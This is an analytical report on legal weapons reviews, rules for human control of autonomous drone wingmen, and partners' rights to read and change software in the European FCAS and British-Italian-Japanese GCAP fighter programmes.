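In a joint programme, one country's slow legal review can delay an update for every partner. If Italy's lawyers clear an update in a week and Japan's need two months, the partners must either all wait or fly different versions. Waiting could be dangerous if the update corrects a fault or counters a new enemy tactic. Britain can fast-track urgent reviews and give the first advice orally, but its lawyers would still need good test results to give reliable advice on a retrained neural network.

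### Evidence that reviewers may not see

In practice, a partner's lawyers may not get all the evidence they want, because states classify much of what they know about their weapons and companies guard their software. The lawyers may know the missile's range and the wingman's overall success rate but not which pictures the engineers used for training.

American technology adds another barrier because the United States controls arms exports, including software and technical data, through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A European or Japanese reviewer may need a licence from Washington before an American supplier can explain how its product works.

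Khachatryan uses Fury, an aircraft the company Anduril was developing for the US Air Force, as an example. If a European state bought it, the state would have to conduct its own Article 36 review. But Anduril would want to protect its trained software as a trade secret, and the export rules would keep critical parts in encrypted modules. If the state's lawyers could not examine how the software tells a threat from a false signal, they could not confirm that their forces could use the aircraft lawfully. The state might then breach its Article 36 duty if it went ahead.

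Lawyers widely accept that states have a duty to review imported weapons, but some of Khachatryan's claims about Fury are the author's own interpretation. The article appeared before the aircraft had flown. It cites no technical document for the claims that Fury's software already selects and ranks targets, or that a single update could let it attack with minimal human input. It is also inconsistent about the pilot's role. In one passage, the aircraft needs a person's authorisation to attack (a human in the loop), while in others it can attack unless a person vetoes it (a human on the loop). Khachatryan calls both "on the loop". A reviewer would first have to establish which of the two applies.

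The argument about evidence holds despite these problems, because it would apply to any wingman with secret targeting software. But it may overstate the need to see the code, since a lawyer would learn little from reading millions of learned parameters about whether the software confuses lorries with launchers. A better test would be to let the buyer's engineers run the software on scenes of their choice, without seeing its code or parameters. They would still want the training records, which help predict where the software will fail. If the supplier refused both the test and the records, the lawyers could insist that a pilot approve every attack, but the pilot would still depend on software the lawyers had been unable to check.

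Partners who develop the aircraft together are in a stronger position than a customer because they can write access to tests and training records into the development contract. They might still be denied data on American parts. If they bought a recognition module from a US company, for example, the licence could let their engineers install it but not let their lawyers see the trial results. Lawand and colleagues advise buyers to obtain all the relevant data before they sign, while they can still refuse the purchase.

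### Sharing the work

Three separate reviews of one aircraft repeat a good deal of work, but partners can't fully merge them because a state cannot delegate its duty to review a weapon. Lawand and colleagues say that a state buying a weapon cannot simply rely on another state's evaluation, and Buchan agrees. This is their interpretation, since Article 36 does not mention other states' reviews, but it follows naturally from the wording. Each state must determine whether the weapon would break the rules that apply to it, and a foreign lawyer would be assessing the weapon against another state's obligations.

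The safest arrangement is for the partners to agree on a common set of tests, put the results in one file and let each state's lawyers draw their own conclusions. Belgium already accepts other states' test results. Similarly, Pentagon lawyers often share reviews across the American armed services, but a service that acquires the same weapon must still obtain its own review. Khachatryan suggests adding tools that would let allies check which autonomy settings each national fleet has received. These would help partners confirm that the aircraft in service still matches the one their lawyers approved.

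Mutual recognition, under which Italy would treat Britain's approval as its own, would save more work. In that pure form, it fails the test of non-delegation, and it would also hide the differences between the partners' policies on lost links and self-defence. A weaker version may be acceptable. The Netherlands can treat a foreign government's assessment as an assurance if that government is willing to substantiate it, or if past dealings give reason to trust its reviews. Dutch lawyers never regard a manufacturer's assurance of legality as sufficient. For the wingman, a partner could reasonably accept another's finding about the missile's fragments, which injure people in the same way whoever fires it, and still examine the targeting software for itself.

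A joint review body could bring together more engineers and lawyers than a small ministry can afford. Khachatryan proposes one for the whole of NATO, which would suit France, Germany and Spain but exclude Japan, which is not a member, so GCAP would need its own. Whether that body was lawful would depend on its powers. If it advised the three governments and each then made its own determination, the duty to review would remain with each state, as Article 36 requires. If two governments could outvote the third, the third would have handed its decision to others. Belgium's national commission is a useful model. It usually decides unanimously, and when it cannot, it records the different opinions for the chief of defence.

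The campaign group Article 36 would object that all these schemes let governments that want the weapon judge whether it is lawful. It warns that national reviews may be too narrow and inconsistent, and calls for international rules on autonomous weapons instead. A joint body would make reviews more consistent within a programme, but its members would all have invested in the aircraft.

The best choice for GCAP seems to be for the partners to share test evidence and for each government to judge for itself whether a weapon is lawful. A joint body could organise the tests if the partners want one. This would not require a new treaty, because the three governments can already give the GCAP Agency further tasks. They would do well to decide before the main trials begin, while lawyers' questions can still change what the engineers test.

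## What did the French, German and Spanish partners do about their differences?

France, Germany and Spain had seven years to make such arrangements for the Future Combat Air System. If they agreed on a common rule for autonomous attacks, they did not publish it. The fullest public record of any discussion comes from the FCAS Forum, an expert panel that Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up in 2019.

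### The expert panel

Fraunhofer FKIE announced that the panel would propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for the project. Members worked without pay and answered only to their own consciences. In *Ethics of defence*, an FCAS Forum article from late 2020, they accepted that FCAS would be pointless without a high level of automation. They wanted to know how an automated decision could remain a human one, and they hoped to give the engineers a list of ethical requirements and a method for meeting them.

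Reimund Neugebauer, then president of the Fraunhofer organisation, set a stricter standard when he spoke of ensuring full human control "at all times and under all circumstances". Taken literally, that would forbid an uncrewed wingman from attacking after losing its link to the pilot, a case that the governments' positions mostly leave open. But Fraunhofer could not bind the three governments, and the panel could only advise.

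The panel held seven events between September 2019 and March 2023, according to the agendas and attendance lists in FCAS Forum's *Topics & Protocols* (2023). The guests were unusually varied for an arms project. In October 2020 they included the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Catholic bishop for the German armed forces, a novelist, and several generals and peace researchers. Airbus called the panel independent, though Airbus executives opened most of the meetings and Airbus engineers wrote some of the papers it discussed.

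Nearly everyone on the lists worked for a German institution. The exceptions include academics from Zurich and Vienna, a retired American general and one Spanish officer, Colonel Luis Villar, who ran Spain's FCAS office and attended in October 2021. The lists include nobody from a French ministry, the French armed forces or Dassault, the French company that led work on the fighter.

The organisers' 2020 article called for bringing in France and Spain in good time. The panel made this one of its two objectives for 2021, but then decided to wait for an in-person meeting that autumn. Colonel Villar attended, but the lists for 2022 and 2023 include no Spanish or French officials. The panel could therefore help the German government and Airbus work out their own views, but it could hardly settle a disagreement with the French government.

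### What the partners told each other in October 2021

The minutes of the meeting that Villar attended (FCAS Forum, 2021) come closest to showing how the three states handled the subject. One participant reported that France had "its own procedures and formats" for discussing the responsible use of AI, and hoped that the separate discussions would converge. The minutes do not describe the French procedures, but these probably included the defence ethics committee, which had advised in April 2021 that France should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons and attach conditions to partially autonomous ones. Spain was having similar discussions but had not yet formalised them, and was particularly interested in the ethics of target recognition.

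Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who sat on the panel, had observed in 2020 that France was more open to military autonomy and Germany more cautious. The French discussion was taking place elsewhere, so the panel had little chance to learn how much that difference would matter to an engineer.

The minutes also record that the nations need to reach compromises where their positions diverge. The speaker may have meant positions on autonomy or on military requirements in general, since the statement comes between a remark about the joint project team and the account of Spain's ethical discussions. In either case, the minutes don't describe a procedure for reaching a compromise or name anyone who would decide if the three states failed to reach one.

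In June 2021, France and Germany sent a joint paper to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, proposing that states commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command. Other autonomous weapons would be acceptable under conditions that included, according to the minutes' summary, "appropriate/sufficient human control". The two governments therefore agreed on what to rule out while FCAS was still in its early stages, but the condition they set for other autonomous weapons was not one that engineers could measure.

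Some of the vagueness is due to timing, because planners had only recently cut ten possible designs for the whole system to two or three. A participant remarked that it is harder to regulate technologies that nobody has developed yet, and that FCAS had the same difficulty among its three nations. This is a fair point about detailed rules, since nobody could write a test for software that did not exist. But governments can decide whether a wingman that loses its link should hold its fire before they know what the wingman looks like, so timing is a weaker excuse for leaving that question open.

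### A truck that the pilot cannot recognise

The panel's most concrete work was a demonstrator for "ethics by design", the idea that engineers should receive ethical requirements along with the technical ones. Airbus engineers had first taken a general checklist of 131 questions, written by an EU expert group for AI of all kinds, and answered it for selected uses of AI in FCAS. According to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021), panel members objected that the list would suit Facebook just as well and that nobody could derive a design from it. They wanted to study particular cases in detail, with pilots involved.

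The engineers chose the search for an SA-22 Greyhound, a Russian air defence system on a heavy four-axle truck with a radar and twelve missiles. Its crew can have it ready within five minutes, and it needs four to six seconds to fire after acquiring a target. Some construction vehicles have a similar frame, so badly trained software may confuse the two, and the crew can make this more likely by pulling a coloured tarpaulin over the truck.

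The demonstrator covered find, fix and track, the first three steps of the kill chain. Automatic target recognition software searched the sensor picture and classified what it found. The operator then saw a proposed identification, with the percentage likelihood that the vehicle was an SA-22, and could confirm the target, reject it or ask for more information. The scenario stopped there. When asked how it would fit into a longer sequence of actions, the presenters said it was a very first step.

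The operator can ask for more information instead of only answering yes or no, but this option is useful only if there is time. The first sketch, in April 2021, had apparently allowed 30 seconds for a decision. A participant called that very unrealistic in an aircraft, where the window is usually three to five seconds. The panel's answer was to collect and process data earlier, for example from satellites, so that the operator would have the necessary information before having to decide. This could give a pilot real control over an attack on a parked vehicle. It would help less with a moving one, because the earlier data might no longer show who or what is beside it.

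The percentages caused the most argument at the October meeting. Participants asked whether a given figure meant that the operator should engage, and someone suggested that the rules of engagement might settle this. The legal answer was that such rules will never set a clear percentage. The person who acts must be sure, must decide whether 70 or 80 per cent is good enough, and is legally responsible for the result. From an operator's point of view, this was nothing new, because pilots have always acted on probabilities, in fog or under stress, without seeing a number. Others worried that one person would read 80 per cent as high and another as low.

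Both sides had a point. A fixed threshold would be a poor rule, since how much doubt a pilot can accept depends on whether the truck is in a field or outside a hospital. But hiding the figure would deprive the pilot of a warning without making the software any more certain. More seriously, the figure may be wrong. As in the earlier example of launchers and lorries, a percentage that was accurate in tests will be too high wherever real targets are rarer than in the tests. Someone replying at the meeting touched on this by stressing that the displayed confidence must be consistent with reality. The panel also expected operators to learn in training what the percentages meant, but that would help only if the engineers had corrected the percentages for the place where the aircraft was flying.

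Participants also complained that the display gave no reason for its identification. Airbus had already developed the recognition software, but the explanations were still a mock-up of what might be possible later. According to the minutes, the German air force had confirmed that recognising the target in this scenario was hopeless without AI. The panel rightly took this as evidence that the tool was useful, but it also means that an operator who pressed "confirm" could not have checked the identification by eye. Without a good explanation or a second sensor, the operator would mostly have been accepting the software's judgement.

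The demonstrator worked well as a way to find out what engineers needed to ask, because it turned a general demand for human control into questions about seconds, percentages and reasons. But the minutes contain no record of a trial comparing pilots with and without the software, and participants were still asking whether it would reduce errors or create new ones. They also noted that it only classified vehicles; the harder task of telling a military target from a civilian one was left for later. The meeting closed with a request to define the scenario's ethical challenge more precisely.

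The demonstrator also had little bearing on the governments' differences. All three accept an attack in which a person confirms the target, and the scenario left out the harder cases of a lost link or an incoming missile. The demonstrator's named developers came from Airbus, Fraunhofer and a small German software company. The panel heard updates on it in October 2022 and March 2023, but no public document shows that its results became requirements for the aircraft.

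### Why the joint fighter failed

Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron decided at a summit in Montenegro on 5 June 2026 to give up the fighter, and the decision became public three days later. According to Space War's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan*, the official German explanation was that the companies would not be able to agree on a joint aircraft.

The companies had been fighting over who was in charge. Dassault wanted Airbus to work as a subcontractor, while Airbus accepted Dassault as prime contractor but asked for what it called "interdependency", according to Second Line of Defense's *From Fighter to Cloud* (2026). Airbus had two thirds of the work on the fighter because it represented both Germany and Spain. German reports that Dassault had demanded 80 per cent of the work, which Dassault denied, added to the distrust. Großwald's *Germany and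 France Abandon the Joint FCAS Fighter After Eight Years* says there was also a dispute over intellectual property, and that Merz would not have Germany pay for a jet on which its industry was only a subcontractor.

The two air forces also wanted different aircraft. France needed a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and fly from an aircraft carrier. "That's not what we currently need in the German military," Merz said of such a jet in February 2026, as CSDS (2026), a Brussels research centre, reports. Germany wanted a large, long-range fighter for air combat, with more stealth than the American F-35 and room inside for bigger missiles, according to Aviation Week's *Europe’s Future Fighter Shifts From Deadlock To Divorce* (2026). Dassault's concept drawings had differed from Airbus's throughout the programme.

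France's wish to land on a carrier still divided the partners, although it was already in the common requirement that the French and German generals signed in 2018. In 2020 the French Senate argued that the partners had to define a shared need and not merely list their national ones. It cited as a warning the NH90 helicopter, which European states had ordered in 27 versions. Yet the Senate also remarked that the widest range of needs essentially matched those of the French forces, a view that German planners might not have shared. French experts told Archambault that the carrier and nuclear requirements belonged to France's national part of the system and not to the common core. The partners had apparently signed the common requirement without agreeing on how much of the aircraft it settled.

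German defence minister Boris Pistorius blamed industrial tensions for most of the failure. Archambault puts more of the blame on governments, which had still not settled the fighter's size by September 2025. The French institute IRIS considers the two governments as responsible as the companies. Archambault and IRIS are more convincing, because the two companies could hardly agree on a design while the governments disagreed about the aircraft's purpose. The industrial dispute was also real, but France's Safran and Germany's MTU divided the engine work in advance and cooperated fairly well, at least until Spain joined.

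### The parts that would have carried the autonomy

The remote carriers and the combat cloud matter more than the fighter for rules on human control. Airbus led work on both. The missile maker MBDA was responsible for the lighter carriers, and Thales of France and Indra of Spain were Airbus's partners on the cloud. Archambault found that the companies had cooperated well on the cloud and that work on the carriers had recovered from early difficulties. But the companies could make only limited progress by themselves. The partners never agreed on Item Zero, a common plan that was supposed to set the objectives and define how all the parts would connect. If they had wanted one rule on human approval for the fighter, carriers and cloud, Item Zero would have been a natural place to put it.

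In June, Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026) reported that the uncrewed aircraft and the cloud would move into their next development phase. Macron said in July that work on the cloud and other projects was still progressing (Loeve and Mackenzie, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, had dismissed the cloud, telling French senators that "a cloud is water vapour", according to Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* (2026). Sprenger's *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (2026) described German and Spanish companies asking for money to continue once their contracts ran out.

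By autumn the partners were making separate plans for their aircraft. France's 2027 budget includes €2.74 billion for a phase meant to fly a prototype fighter, either nationally or in a new partnership (Großwald, *France Moves the SCAF Fighter to a New Format*, 2026). France is also looking for an uncrewed wingman for the F5, the next version of its Rafale fighter. It has opened the search to all candidate concepts, sent industry an international request for information and scheduled a 2028 trial of a fighter with a wingman (Großwald, *France Opens the Rafale F5's Combat-Drone Escort to All Candidate Concepts*, 2026). In late November the German defence ministry favoured developing a new fighter with Spain and Sweden, though Wolf's *Taurus Neo* (2026) stressed that Germany had not decided.

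The Franco-German tank project has developed similarly. *After the Fighter, the Tank* (Tran, 2026) describes talk of falling back on a combat cloud for the two armies. Under the July plan, according to OSW's *Franco-German deterrence exercises and defence cooperation planning* (2026), France and Germany would work together on eight areas of technology, and each would build the results into its own vehicles.

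If the air projects follow that pattern, the main thing left to agree will be the collaborative combat standard that the two governments promised in July. The Franco-German Defence and Security Council wants the standard to make information sharing both "sovereign" and "interoperable", so it will have to let the aircraft exchange target data without giving one country command of the other's weapons. The standard could also require each message about a target to show whether a person has confirmed the identification. This would be a modest but useful rule, though the council has not proposed it.

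### Did rules on autonomy contribute to the break-up?

There is no public evidence that the partners did anything about their differences over human control. Archambault's account of the programme's failure, based on interviews with people from government, the armed forces, research and industry, does not mention the issue, and neither Merz nor Pistorius gave it as a reason. Both sides aired their other grievances freely for more than a year, so a serious quarrel over autonomous weapons would probably have become public too, though the governments may have argued about it in secret.

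More likely, the partners never had to choose. The programme stalled before its second phase, in which the companies were to build demonstrators, and until that phase each government could keep its own view of human control without affecting the others. FCAS therefore can't show whether different rules on autonomy would break up a joint programme, or whether the compromises mentioned in 2021 would have held.

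The dispute over carrier landings is a closer guide, though only by analogy. The partners knew about that difference from the start and covered it in a signed requirement, but it still divided them eight years later. They would find it easier to agree on a phrase such as "sufficient human control" than on a requirement that the aircraft be able to land on a ship, but engineers would have more trouble telling whether their design met it.

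## How does the British-Italian-Japanese programme leave each partner its own rules?

Britain, Italy and Japan have set up the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) so that they need to agree on less than France, Germany and Spain, which needed a common plan for their aircraft and never agreed on one. The GCAP partners are designing one fighter together, but each expects to be able to operate its own fleet (freedom of action) and change the aircraft and its software (freedom of modification) without another state's permission.

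When the partners explain these principles, they talk about sovereignty and industry rather than autonomous weapons. But the same freedoms would let each government apply its own rule on human control.

### Lessons from American fighters

Japan's wish for independence goes back to the 1980s, when it wanted to build its own fighter and the United States pressed it to develop one jointly, based on the American F-16. Even in the joint project, Japan could not get critical technology such as the flight controls, as Sadamasa Oue of the Asia Pacific Initiative recounts in a chapter of Marrone's *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK* (2025). Japan later bought the American F-35 but had no part in developing it. It has no access to the aircraft's technology and has to keep up with frequent, expensive software updates. In 2018 Lockheed Martin offered Japan a cross between the F-22 and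 the F-35 but would not guarantee to disclose the F-35's core technology, and the plan fell through. For its next fighter, Japan insisted on being able to make repairs and updates on its own judgement.

Italy joined the F-35 programme as a second-tier partner. American firms kept control of the key technologies, and Italy received some of them as "black boxes", components whose workings it could not examine. Italian officials and company staff told Marrone's team that they wanted no black boxes in GCAP. They also wanted the three partners to share all the technology, partly so that each could develop its own variant if they later stopped working together.

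Britain, the only top-tier partner in the F-35, had less to complain about. It worried more about losing an industry that can design a whole fighter. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that Britain would lose that ability for good without GCAP (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Britain also understood what Japan wanted. In September 2020 the official in charge of Britain's future combat aircraft wrote in a Japanese newspaper that an equal partnership would give both countries "the freedom of modifications we both need".

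### What the freedoms would mean for an autonomy setting

The new fighter might be able to give its wingmen a standing order, like the pilot's permission in the earlier example to attack any launcher along a stretch of coast for thirty minutes. If the common software had a switch for this function, freedom of action would let Britain leave it on and Italy turn it off across its fleet without asking the other partners.

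A partner needs freedom of modification when the switch does not fit its policy. Japan might want to allow standing orders only over open sea, or to cancel them whenever the link to the pilot fails. If the common software offers only "on" and "off", someone has to write the extra rule, test it and install it in Japanese aircraft. With full freedom of modification, Japan could do this itself.

The same freedom would let a partner loosen a limit. Even if Italy had agreed to pay for standing orders because the common version expired after thirty minutes, Britain could extend the limit to six hours in its own aircraft. The two freedoms therefore let a cautious government keep strict limits on its own aircraft, but give it no control over what its partners do with code it helped pay for. This is awkward for Japan because its red line covers research and development as well as use.

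A right to change software is also of little use to a partner whose engineers don't understand how it works. Marrone warns that Italy will have freedom of modification only if its own industry, above all Leonardo, can follow the technology throughout development. Defense News (2026) reports that Italy's defence minister has already accused Britain of holding technology back. Edgewing's power to approve changes as design authority is also hard to reconcile with a partner's freedom to make them alone.

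Dividing the software may ease this conflict. Tony Osborne of Aviation Week told the International Relations and Defence Committee that Sweden's Gripen fighter keeps its flight-safety software separate from its mission software, so engineers can add a weapon or sensor without certifying the flight software again. Bronk said that BAE Systems intended to do the same in GCAP. Most autonomy settings would probably belong to the mission software, so Edgewing could keep tight control of the flight software and still let each partner set its own rules for attacks. A partner's lawyers might have to review changes to those rules, but the other partners would have no safety reason to object.

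### What the treaty provides

The three governments signed the GCAP treaty in December 2023 and ratified it the following year. In the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, freedom of action appears only in the preamble, as one of the partners' goals, and freedom of modification does not appear. If a partner has an enforceable right to either, it must come from another document.

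The treaty creates an organisation made up of a steering committee and the GCAP Agency. Each government appoints the same number of representatives to the committee, which has overall control and a rotating chair. The committee directs the agency, which runs the programme and places the contracts. The Italian Ministry of Defence (2025) announced that the agency shares a headquarters with Edgewing in Reading, in southern England. Some decisions, such as amending the treaty or opening negotiations with a new member, must be unanimous. The treaty leaves the process for most other decisions to a further arrangement, so it is unclear whether two partners could outvote the third on a software requirement.

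Article 11 seems to offer a cautious government some protection. It requires the agency to meet the partners' requirements while complying with "all regulatory requirements relevant in each Party". If a ministry's rule on human approval counts as a regulatory requirement, the agency can't ignore it when ordering software. But the phrase more naturally covers matters such as aircraft safety. The partners' standards of human control are mostly policies and ministry instructions, so lawyers could argue about whether they qualify. Even if they do, Article 11 binds the agency, not the air forces, which will decide how to use the aircraft.

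Article 12 gives partners a more practical way to get what they want, because the agency places contracts for joint requirements and, "where requested", for requirements that only one or two nations have. A partner could use this to order its own autonomy setting, or a lock that prevents the fighter from sending standing orders. The article does not specify who would pay, or whether the other partners could refuse.

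Japan might decide, for example, that its fighters must cancel every standing order when the link fails, and ask the agency to procure this as a single-nation requirement. If the requirement proved impossible to meet, perhaps because it would disturb the common design, the agency would have to propose a solution to the steering committee. If the committee refused Japan's request, Japan could argue that the agency was breaching Article 11. But under Article 57 the partners settle disputes about the treaty by consultation, without a court or arbitrator. Japan would have to keep negotiating, give way or leave the programme, which normally requires twelve months' notice.

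Leaving the programme would probably be expensive. Trevor Taylor, who studies defence procurement at RUSI, told the International Relations and Defence Committee that the agreements behind joint projects usually make withdrawal difficult. Britain had to pay tens of millions of pounds when it left the Boxer armoured vehicle project. A partner that discovers late that a function in the common design conflicts with its policy may therefore prefer to stay and leave that function switched off.

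The treaty sets no rule on human control and does not mention autonomy or artificial intelligence, but the partners may have agreed on a rule elsewhere. The text leaves more than a dozen subjects to "further arrangements", including the detailed tasks of the agency, and not all of those arrangements are public. Taylor told the committee that the treaty was only part of the understanding between the governments, and that the memorandum behind it was classified. The memorandum could contain a shared minimum, such as requiring a person to approve every attack on a crewed aircraft.

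### Why each partner develops its own wingmen

Osborne told the committee in March 2024 that he believed the treaty covered only the crewed fighter and that each nation would decide its own approach to drones. That matches the programme's work so far, although formal responsibility for the wingman drones was still unsettled in May 2026. The treaty would allow either national or joint drones, because it mentions neither fighters nor drones and defines GCAP as whatever work the partners carry out through their joint organisation. The partners could therefore add a joint wingman later, probably without amending the treaty.

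The schedule is one likely reason for keeping the wingmen national. Senior Japanese air force officers told Bronk that they needed the fighter by 2035. A joint wingman would give the partners another set of requirements and work shares to negotiate. The partners' existing fleets also differ. In the 2040s Italy expects to fly more than 180 F-35s and upgraded Eurofighters alongside the new fighter, and Marrone argues that Italy's wingmen should be able to work with all of them.

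The partners are not equally far along with uncrewed wingmen. Britain, which calls them "autonomous collaborative platforms", wants them to increase the number of aircraft in its air force, and shows little interest in extending Eurofighter production. It can build on Taranis, an uncrewed stealth prototype from BAE Systems that impressed Bronk. In Italy, Marrone found very little public progress by March 2025 and called for a new start. However, Leonardo was using a laboratory in Turin to test whether a pilot can manage a fighter and several wingmen at once.

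Japan is working partly with the United States. In December 2022, as GCAP was being launched, the two defence ministries said they had begun discussing autonomous systems that could complement Japan's next fighter. Japan had also opened talks with the US Air Force on a network to link the new aircraft with others such as the F-35. The Japanese defence ministry requested 3.8 billion yen, about $25 million, in its 2025 budget for research on a network in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft would fight together.

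This cooperation could give Japan software for its wingmen sooner than Japan could write its own. But if American companies supply the software, Japan may need the US government's permission to change it, and would then have less freedom to change the wingmen's software than that of the fighter that commands them. American developers would also write the software to meet the Pentagon's standard, whose wording is close to Japan's, so Japanese officials might not object. They would still have to check that the software never operates without any human involvement.

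### Which disagreements return in flight

Developing wingmen nationally lets the partners avoid several disputes. British engineers can write targeting software to British policy without Japanese money, so Japan's limits on development do not apply. The partners do not have to agree on a single rule for wingmen that lose contact with their pilots. A slow legal review in one country does not delay updates to the others' wingmen.

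The partners will still share the fighter, from which pilots will command the wingmen. The partners plan to use artificial intelligence to combine the fighter's sensor data and help the pilot decide, so a British pilot may rely on jointly written software when choosing a target for a British wingman. The designers also have to decide which orders pilots can send from the cockpit. If pilots can send orders only against targets they have selected, Britain will be unable to use standing orders from its new fighters, even if its wingmen can carry them out.

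A mixed formation creates more difficulties. Suppose a British pilot leads an Italian wingman that needs a person's approval for each target. The pilot gives it a standing order to attack any launcher it finds, then turns to another threat. The wingman finds a launcher and requests approval, but the launcher fires before the pilot notices the request. Both countries' software has worked correctly, but the pilot didn't know the wingman would wait for approval.

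The difficulty is more political when the roles are reversed. An Italian pilot might give an uncrewed British wingman a standing order, and if the link then fails, the wingman could attack a launcher that no person has seen. British policy may allow this, but Italy's stated position favours a human decision on each target. The Italian government could avoid the problem by forbidding its pilots to give such orders to any wingman, including an ally's.

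The partners could prevent much of the confusion with a fairly modest agreement on the messages wingmen send to the fighter. Each wingman would report which kinds of order it accepts and what it does when it loses contact, and the fighter would show the pilot only the available choices. Every government could keep its own rule as long as it told its partners what the rule was. Some may hesitate to share this, because an enemy who learned that certain wingmen hold fire when they lose contact would have a good reason to jam them.

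Britain and Italy will probably need such an agreement first, because both belong to NATO and often fly together. Japan is more likely to fight beside the United States, so its wingmen may have to work with American fighters before they work with British ones.

### Germany's possible entry

A fourth partner would bring another set of rules. By early October 2026 Germany had begun exploratory talks with Britain about joining GCAP, though internal German assessments reportedly favoured working with Sweden and Spain (Satam, 2026, *Germany ‘Exploring’ GCAP Entry with UK, Reports Say*). On 8 October the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, invited Germany to join. Berlin agreed to explore the idea but called this "neither a decision nor a pre-decision" (Großwald, 2026, *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan*).

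The talks then widened to the other partners. During a visit to Japan later that month, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the three countries had already made substantial progress in dividing up the industrial work. Japan hoped for a German decision by the start of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Merz Weighs German Role in Japan, Italy and Britain’s GCAP Project* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. On 2 November the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said he wanted to find out very quickly whether all sides were willing to include Germany and whether the mutual conditions for this existed. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Difesa*, which quotes him, does not list the conditions.

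Italy's position was briefly unclear. In mid-November the Financial Times reported that Italy opposed German entry, and Onalert's *GCAP* (2026) reported that Italy wanted Germany to be only an observer. The Italian defence ministry called the Financial Times account "completely misleading" (Sky TG24, 2026, *Progetto Gcap, la Difesa smentisce il FT*). Italy maintained that it fully backed German membership (Kington, 2026, *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program*). On 30 November Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, standing beside Merz in Rome, said that enlargement could benefit everyone but that Italy had to consider it with its partners (Manni, 2026, *Difesa, l’Italia apre alla Germania nella fabbricazione del nuovo jet*).

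Germany had not decided by then. That same day, Satam (2026) reported in *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* that Airbus employee representatives and a German lawmaker opposed joining, fearing that German industry would have a subordinate role. They too preferred a project with Sweden and Spain.

Any one of the three current partners can keep Germany out. Under Article 49 of the treaty, the steering committee must agree unanimously before the agency may negotiate with a possible member, and all three states must consent to the final decision. Under Article 63, the three states may then invite the newcomer to join the treaty. An analyst interviewed by Il Sole 24 Ore expected Britain and Japan to agree if Italy did, because German orders and investment would make the programme easier to afford.

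None of these reports lists human control as a condition for entry. The public discussion is about industry, and il Giornale's *L'Italia apre a Berlino sul supercaccia Gcap* (2026) identifies the division of contracts as the issue still to be settled. Governments could be discussing autonomy in private, but it is at least as likely that they see no need to. If each partner builds its own wingmen, Germany's rules would mainly affect German ones. Bronk expected Germany to struggle politically to develop armed autonomous aircraft, since its parliament took more than twelve years to agree to arm a remotely piloted drone. With separate wingmen, a similar delay would not hold up the British, Italian or Japanese versions.

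Germany would still have reason to raise the subject, because it would be paying for the common fighter, including its ability to send orders. Its demand for continuous human control is hard to reconcile with a standing order that stays in force after the link is lost. Germany could ask for its own version that cancels such orders, under the provision for single-nation requirements.

Germany's influence would depend on the kind of membership it received. Marrone expected Saudi Arabia, an earlier candidate, to enter as a junior partner with limited access to information and limited power over decisions. The treaty has no junior category, and a state that joins gets as many representatives on the steering committee as each founder. If the founders wanted to give Germany less, they would have to write the limits into a separate arrangement or keep Germany outside the treaty as an observer. An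 observer would have no seat on the committee and might learn too little about the software to judge whether it met German rules.

Germany could not join the treaty with a formal reservation about autonomous weapons, because Article 62 forbids reservations. If it wants a guarantee, such as a right to disable standing orders in its own fleet, it would do best to get one in writing before it joins, while the founders want its money. Any later amendment would need the consent of all four states.

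## Who may read, change and update the software?

A written right to disable standing orders would help Germany only if the setting worked. Suppose the German air force turns the function off across its fleet, and the option disappears from pilots' screens. The fighter might still relay a standing order from an ally's aircraft, or the next update might restore the manufacturer's default, which is "on". Pilots' screens would not show either fault, and the air force might not find out until a wingman attacked a target that no person had approved.

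Tests would catch some of these faults, but however often engineers send the forbidden order and see it blocked, they learn only about the situations they thought to try. Someone has to read the code to be confident that nothing bypasses the switch. Reading the code won't show why a neural network mistakes a lorry for a launcher, but the check for a person's approval is normally ordinary program code, which an engineer can follow line by line.

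A partner that has read the source code still has to know that the aircraft runs that code. Aircraft computers run a compiled version, which people can't easily read, and a supplier could install an older version by mistake or a different one on purpose. The partner can guard against this by compiling the source code and comparing the result with the program in the aircraft.

### Four powers

When governments argue about "access" to software, they may mean any of four powers, and a state can hold one without the others.

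| Power | What a partner can do with it | What a partner without it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | Check how the approval rule works and look for hidden functions | The supplier's description of the software |
| Change mission data | Update the library of radar signals and vehicles that the aircraft recognises | Another state's choice of threats and labels |
| Change autonomy settings | Switch off standing orders or shorten their time limit | Someone else to set its fleet as it asked |
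| Certify and load updates | Decide which version is safe to fly and install it | That updates will arrive in time and leave its limits alone |

A change to mission data can widen the range of targets an aircraft may attack autonomously, even if the code and settings stay the same. If a wingman has a standing order to attack any launcher, and somebody adds a type of radar van to its list of launchers, it may then attack radar vans too. A government that controls its autonomy settings but receives its mission data from abroad therefore only partly controls what its aircraft may attack autonomously.

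The power to load updates matters most over a long service life, because a new version can change everything else. Whoever holds that power can also do harm by withholding updates.

### Britain's bargain over the F-35

The best-known dispute over these powers concerned the American F-35, then called the Joint Strike Fighter. In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, went to Washington and threatened to cancel Britain's order unless the United States gave it full access to the aircraft's critical computer codes. The Washington Times (2006) valued the order for 150 aircraft at $21 billion. It also reported that Britain feared the jets could be "switched off" without warning if it did not have the codes.

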